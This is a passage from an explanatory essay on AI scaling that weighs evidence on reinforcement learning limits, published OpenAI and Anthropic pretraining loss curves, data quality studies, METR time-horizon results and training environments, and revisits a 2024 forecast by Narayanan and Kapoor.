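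On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range the model was trained on. This matches the result of Yue and colleagues. On longer problems, training with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, even for problems with 15 to 20. The largest gain was 42 points. The base model could solve some of the problems with 11 to 14 operations when given many attempts, so training on them produced rewards. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were too hard to be useful for training.

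Zhang, Neubig and Yue therefore think the earlier studies disagreed because they tested tasks of different difficulty. Ordinary mathematics and coding benchmarks resemble material that is common in pretraining data, so reinforcement learning has little room to raise pass@k on them and more room on invented tasks.

They also varied the setting of the word problems, so the same calculation might be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When a setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to it. When it made up 1%, all of it simple two-operation problems, the model learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations. This supports part of premise 1, since the model needed some examples, but it needed none of the hard problems in that setting, and those are the problems to which a coverage limit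 would have to apply.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof by Davis and Recht that algorithms of this kind can make no progress if the base model can't generate any correct answers. A model trained only on problems it can't solve therefore stays stuck, but one trained on problems of rising difficulty can still improve, because success on one level can make the next level possible. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing new practice problems in this way as the model improves. Someone still has to supply the problems and a way to check the answers, but not the solutions.

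### The S-shaped curve

Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems does level off. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on measuring how, a GPU-hour being one hour of work by one specialised chip. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, going through them repeatedly, and tracked its average success rate on 1,000 problems they had held back. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

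R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the computation used, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. The model has made half of its total gain when C reaches C_mid, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the values for the paper's best method, the model has made 90% of the gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times, so further training can add only the last 1%.

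The formula, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. Of the training methods compared, the paper's own had the highest fitted ceiling, at 0.61. Three repeated runs suggested an uncertainty of about 0.02 in these ceilings.

The choices that developers make affect the curve in different ways:

| Raised the ceiling | Mainly changed the speed |
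|---|---|
| A larger model | Keeping the chips busy while the parameters change |
| Room for longer reasoning, 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | How to average the loss over attempts |
| More problems in each update | How to scale the rewards |
| A better loss function | |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | |

In one comparison, more precise arithmetic alone raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so rounding errors had caused part of what looked like the model's own performance limit. The division in the table isn't perfectly clean, though, because when Khatri and colleagues removed individual improvements from their finished method, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling, including the ones with less precise arithmetic or an older loss function. Longer reasoning and larger updates slowed early progress, so a developer who compared only short runs would have rejected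 them.

An S-shaped formula always has a ceiling, so a good fit is only limited evidence that the true curve has one at that exact level. The researchers chose this shape because it gave more stable fits than a power law, and a success rate can't exceed 100% anyway. The ceiling also applies only to one model, one method and one collection of problems, so it is an example of the narrow claim, which was never in much doubt. Because the curve tracks average success, it doesn't show whether the model gained new abilities or became more reliable at old ones.

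*How to scale RL* (2025), in the newsletter Interconnects, makes a related criticism that the study doesn't show the effects of different data or how to choose a base model. It also predicts that a shortage of harder problems will become a limitation as researchers move to stronger models. The study does offer one clue about base models, because a much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the computation for reinforcement learning. Improvements in pretraining can therefore raise the ceiling of later training.

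### What the gains cost

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning takes a very large amount of computation to improve models. He compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using a hundred times more computation for reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME problems from roughly 33% to 66%. Using a hundred times more computation to let the model reason for longer when answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the rate for reinforcement learning, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training computation.

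He also argued that most of the benefit comes from longer reasoning. In one of his examples, training improved the model somewhat when the length of its answers was fixed, but letting it write about 30 times as much improved it more. Unlike training, which developers pay for once, longer answers cost them money every time somebody uses the model.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because developers started with so little of it. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total training cost by only 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought leading developers were close to that point. He estimated that an improvement comparable to a GPT generation would take about a million times more reinforcement learning, and concluded that one more cheap jump might be possible,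 but not many.

His figures are rough, since OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axes, and the comparison covers only a few benchmarks. It also keeps the training method roughly constant, while Khatri and colleagues found that methods differ greatly in how much computation they need and how high their performance can go. The large amount of computation needed with last year's methods is therefore weaker evidence about how much next year's will need.

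Longer reasoning is also harder to separate from ability than the argument suggests. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning enabled models to make productive use of long chains of thought. A model that can check a step, find a mistake and try another route has acquired something useful, even if using it takes many tokens. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) treats reasoning as a search through a network of learned skills. In this theory, accuracy grows roughly with the logarithm of the computation used for an answer, so each further gain takes a multiple of the computation needed for the last, as Ord says. But longer reasoning can also produce sudden improvements on tasks where making models bigger had stopped helping.

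Models have improved a great deal since Ord wrote, for example on ARC-AGI-3 and in mathematics. That makes it hard to argue that the large amount of compute reinforcement learning needs had brought progress near its end in 2025. It doesn't settle whether his exchange rate was right, because better methods, larger models and longer reasoning could each have contributed.

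## What the record of large language models from 2022 to 2026 shows

For most of these years, outsiders could measure only finished models, whose abilities come from a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic had separate figures for pretraining but kept them secret until late 2026.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5, where perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss.

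The loss then changed very little for almost three years. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2's loss was hardly better than GPT-4's, and that the loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI hasn't released.

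Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the figures. The loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, getting from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken almost seven years. The factor of seven is uncertain because there are so few models, and 机器之心 reports METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. The first line also averages an early drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with a long stretch in which the loss barely changed.

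This curve would have looked like a plateau in December 2025, but it plots loss against release dates, which don't show how much more data or computation OpenAI was using. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis.

### Explanations for the flat years and the fall

One explanation for the flat years is that OpenAI wasn't scaling up pretraining very much. The best evidence is GPT-4.5, a larger model from the middle of this period, which reached a pretraining loss of 0.876 when GPT-4o and its relatives were at about 0.90. OpenAI then released o3, whose pretraining loss was back at 0.902. Raschka says most of the attention in this period went to reinforcement learning and the software around the models. If this explanation is right, the flat stretch resembles the curves of the small speech models, which levelled off while larger models trained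 on the same recordings kept improving.

The later fall in loss could come from research that had accumulated in the meantime, since better methods can lower it without more compute. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with under 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). According to 机器之心, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits algorithmic progress with most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years.

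AI systems may also have helped with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI help probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Even if OpenAI had the same speed-up, a doubling would leave much of a sevenfold change unexplained, although loss and overall ability are different measures.

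The training data may also have come to resemble the held-out text, which is all code from OpenAI. Training later models on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, would lower their loss on this text even if they were no better at predicting medical articles. Raschka expects developers to keep adjusting the share of code in the training data, among other things.

Finally, the shape could be partly an artefact of measurement, as Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. He also mentions a concern about the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would cover more text and be harder to predict, so a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91.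 GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement that the chart doesn't show. This could account for some of the flatness, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan points out that smaller choices, such as changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, can also lead to a worse loss but an equally good finished model. Two models with the same loss may therefore not be equally good starting points for further training.

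### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own losses. As Faisal explains, the two companies use different test data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The scores in the table come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*).

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
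|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

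Whether the curve is much steeper in 2026, as 机器之心 describes it, depends on which models one compares. From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, it fell by 0.013 in about seven months, or about 0.022 a year, which is only slightly faster. The steepening comes mainly from three internal models, whose losses fell from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November. That is about 0.05 a year, roughly three times the early rate, but three models over three months are a weak basis for a trend.

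Anthropic's curve makes it less likely that the fall at OpenAI is purely an artefact, since a second company with different test data also reached new lows in 2026. But Anthropic's curve doesn't show a sevenfold acceleration, so something particular to OpenAI probably contributed to the sharp bend in its curve, such as a return to pretraining after years of neglect or a test set that happened to suit the newer models.

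### What the curves can't test

To test whether more data stops helping once it covers every task, researchers would have to keep the method fixed, add more data of the same kind and see whether error stopped falling. But OpenAI and Anthropic changed their data, model sizes and training methods from one model to the next. If error stayed flat, the company could have spent its effort elsewhere. If error fell, the new data could have included tasks that the old data lacked. A supporter of the coverage argument can accept either result by saying that the data didn't cover every task yet.

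The curves are evidence against a cruder claim, common in 2024 and 2025, that pretraining had already reached its ceiling. OpenAI got well past whatever limit the flat years reflected.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding company Magic, comes closer to a proper test. It gives the loss of four models built with one recipe, each with roughly ten times the computation of the last. On private code that the models hadn't seen, the losses were 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte. This unit measures loss per unit of text instead of per token, so differences between tokenizers don't distort the comparison. The last increase in computation helped much less than the earlier ones, and the same was true on research papers and mathematics problems. This could be the beginning of a plateau for that recipe, or just one disappointing run.

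Changing the recipe made a bigger difference. On the same code, Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the best open models, with about one forty-eighth of the computation DeepSeek's recipe needed. The loss curve for one recipe can therefore flatten while the best available loss keeps falling, as happened with the older vision and recommendation systems.

### Abilities that grew while the loss stood still

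OpenAI's models improved enormously during the flat years. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, the scores were:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it made possible account for much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI has said that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it.

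Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss tends to set a lower bound on what it can do but no upper bound. OpenAI's pretraining arguably plateaued between 2023 and 2025, but its models' abilities kept improving.

The pattern extends beyond two companies. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models that anyone can download and that had the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. The result changed little whether he measured the loss on code, web pages or other text. By this estimate, about half of recent progress among open models would have happened even if pretraining had not improved. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading closed models, and it might not hold if developers had to rely on later training alone.

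Since early 2026 the mismatch has reversed. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster than before, while METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index, according to 机器之心. In a research note of 5 December, METR suggested as a possible explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its usual research. If newer models gain less than o3 did from the same amount of extra reasoning, a large improvement in prediction might produce only an ordinary rise in capability scores.

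Loss and abilities are still related. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI observed a model begin to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. But the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI now expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but has not said which. This is consistent with the 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, which said that new abilities follow no known law.

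### Better data or better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of changes in training recipes and changes in text, which the companies' curves combine. They collected openly published recipes for building and training a model, and public collections of text, from 2019 to 2025. They then trained small models on different combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text. They compared the models by their combined score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a fixed text would favour whichever collection resembled it most.

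At the largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the newer text improved performance as much as a 12.0-fold increase in computation. Switching to the newer recipes was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were equivalent to about a 44-fold increase.

The newer collections probably helped because of how their text was selected, not because they are far larger. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run with 10¹⁹ operations uses only about 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 collection had about 9 billion. The 2019 collection consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For a collection from 2025, researchers searched far more of the web and trained a classifier to predict which text would make a model perform better.

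This seems to conflict with the premise that only the presence of a task matters. The 2019 text surely contained plenty of facts and ordinary reasoning, yet better examples made the same amount of training much more effective. A defender of the premise could reply that the filtered text contains more material resembling exam questions, so it covers the benchmarks' tasks better. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

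Its results may not apply to leading models either. Magic's largest run used roughly 100,000 times as much computation. Patel and Han note that small models have little capacity and so benefit most from carefully selected text, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering would also leave so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. The factor of 3.7 also excludes what may be the main contribution of research on models, making very large training runs possible.

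If pretraining does depend mainly on better data, it could stall once developers have found the best data on the web. Patel and Han say this would happen if synthetic data turned out to be of limited use. They didn't test whether it is, but they have no particular reason to expect so. The panel behind Stanford's AI100 study is more pessimistic. According to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel thinks that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that the computation for leading models costs too much. It expects further progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

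The AI100 panel published its report twelve days before OpenAI released its loss curve, and had warned that the report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. The new figures undermine the impression that pretraining had stopped improving, but they don't show that high-quality text is plentiful. Anthropic's modest training budgets also fit the panel's prediction about smarter algorithms rather well. The report is best read as a claim that one way of making progress has become expensive, not as a forecast that models will stop getting better.

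### What METR found in November 2026

METR measures progress in abilities by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on their largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people who took the same tests.

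The models did badly on the tasks in the same study that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

In a simple sense, the training data cover both tasks, because the web contains many descriptions of AI evaluations and a great deal of philosophy, including criticism of other people's arguments. If coverage mattered most, the models should have done reasonably well. The results fit better with the view that the largest gains come where a program can check the answer, because reinforcement learning works best there. However, Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that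 are hard to score, so low performance does not by itself mean that progress has plateaued.

In an analysis by Epoch AI, progress accelerated on three of four measures of ability at around the time that developers began to use more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. On the fourth, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, scores rose at a steady rate throughout. In that benchmark a model has only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress there stayed steady because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. If that is right, the benefits of reinforcement learning carry over only partly, even from one kind of programming to another.

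Test results may also exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons derived from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. In another comparison, extrapolation from benchmarks implied a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore have been about 12 minutes.

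Naam thinks the gap arises because benchmarks favour neat tasks with clear criteria for success. He considers several objections, including that some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be far ahead. His figures for OpenAI still rose between June and October, though much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts would imply, so they are evidence of slower progress in real work rather than of a plateau.

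### Buying practice one skill at a time

When a model does poorly at a task, developers can build a training environment for it, such as a copy of a website with a way to score the model's attempts. Anthropic runs thousands of these environments, according to 机器之心. They can cover tasks that people do every day but rarely write about.

A supply chain of companies now builds environments that teach models to navigate a browser or prepare a financial model in Excel. Patel argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that the size of this business is a bad sign. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. He reasoned that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AI that can do most human work is not close.

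Patel illustrated the problem with a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist mentioned that she had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. The researcher replied that one could easily train a model for that. Patel argued that nobody would build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, when a human assistant could learn both from a few remarks.

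The strength of this argument depends on how much of the world's work consists of rare tasks. Suppose that developers build environments for the 1,000 most common tasks and that models can do only those tasks. If the kth most common task has a frequency proportional to 1/k², the environments cover 99.9% of the work. If the frequency is proportional to 1/k^1.1, they cover only about 53%, and 10,000 environments would raise this to just 62%. In the second case, progress would become very slow long before developers reached the end of the list of tasks, because each new environment would help so few people.

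Patel's dilemma is too simple, though. A company that expects its models to learn on the job in a few years still has reasons to sell a model that can use a spreadsheet now. Some of the practice will be useful even if models do learn on the job, since it is more efficient to teach a common skill once than to have every copy of the model learn it again. Patel grants this for browsers and terminals, but thinks people underestimate how many skills are specific to one company. Models can also learn some things during use, as results on ARC-AGI-3 have since shown for unfamiliar games.

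The trade in environments gives some support to the premise that models do well mainly on tasks like those in their training. It also weakens the premise that the supply of such tasks is limited, because developers can keep making new ones. If models do need such tasks and developers can keep making them, the limit is the cost of building environments. That limit would move if models began to learn more from each environment or if environments became cheaper to build, which AI systems that write software could make happen. Patel himself expected progress to continue, with AI able to do almost all knowledge work within a decade or two.

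### The 2024 forecast in hindsight

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI scaling myths* about 15 months after GPT-4's release. OpenAI's pretraining loss had already stopped falling by then, though the public couldn't know this, and it stayed nearly flat for another year and a half. The article's suggestion that "maybe LLMs are no different" looked increasingly good as a guess about pretraining at the leading company until early 2026. But GPT-4.5 had improved on that plateau simply by being bigger, and later models improved on it far more, so the cause wasn't a lack of new tasks in the data.

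But the essay was about abilities, and those did not level off. GPT-4o, released a month before the essay, scored 127 on Anthropic's index, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. The proofs of 2026 would have been hard to imagine when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. Anyone who read their passage as a forecast that language models would soon stop gaining new abilities was wrong.

That differs slightly from their forecast, which was conditional and concerned only the effect of adding more data. Much of the progress after GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which the passage didn't discuss, so we can't tell from that progress what would have happened if developers had only added more text. The essay's firmer claim, that scaling alone had virtually no chance of leading to AGI, can't be tested against this record either, because no leading developer relied on scaling alone.

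Some of their other predictions were fairly accurate. They had predicted commercial pressure for smaller models, and after GPT-4.5 OpenAI returned to a pretrained model with a higher loss, while Anthropic kept its training budgets lower than people assumed. They had expected dramatic gains from self-play to be the exception, and the most striking results have come in mathematics and code, where programs can check the answers. They were least accurate about how models would perform on unfamiliar tasks, and performance on such tasks was the evidence that had first inclined them towards scepticism.

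Both men now look for the limits elsewhere. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. Newsroom America reports that when METR published its results in November, Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He also thought much more work was needed to understand what models can do. The results on METR's two judgement tasks support his expectation about where models are weak, but a single round of results can't show how quickly they are improving there.
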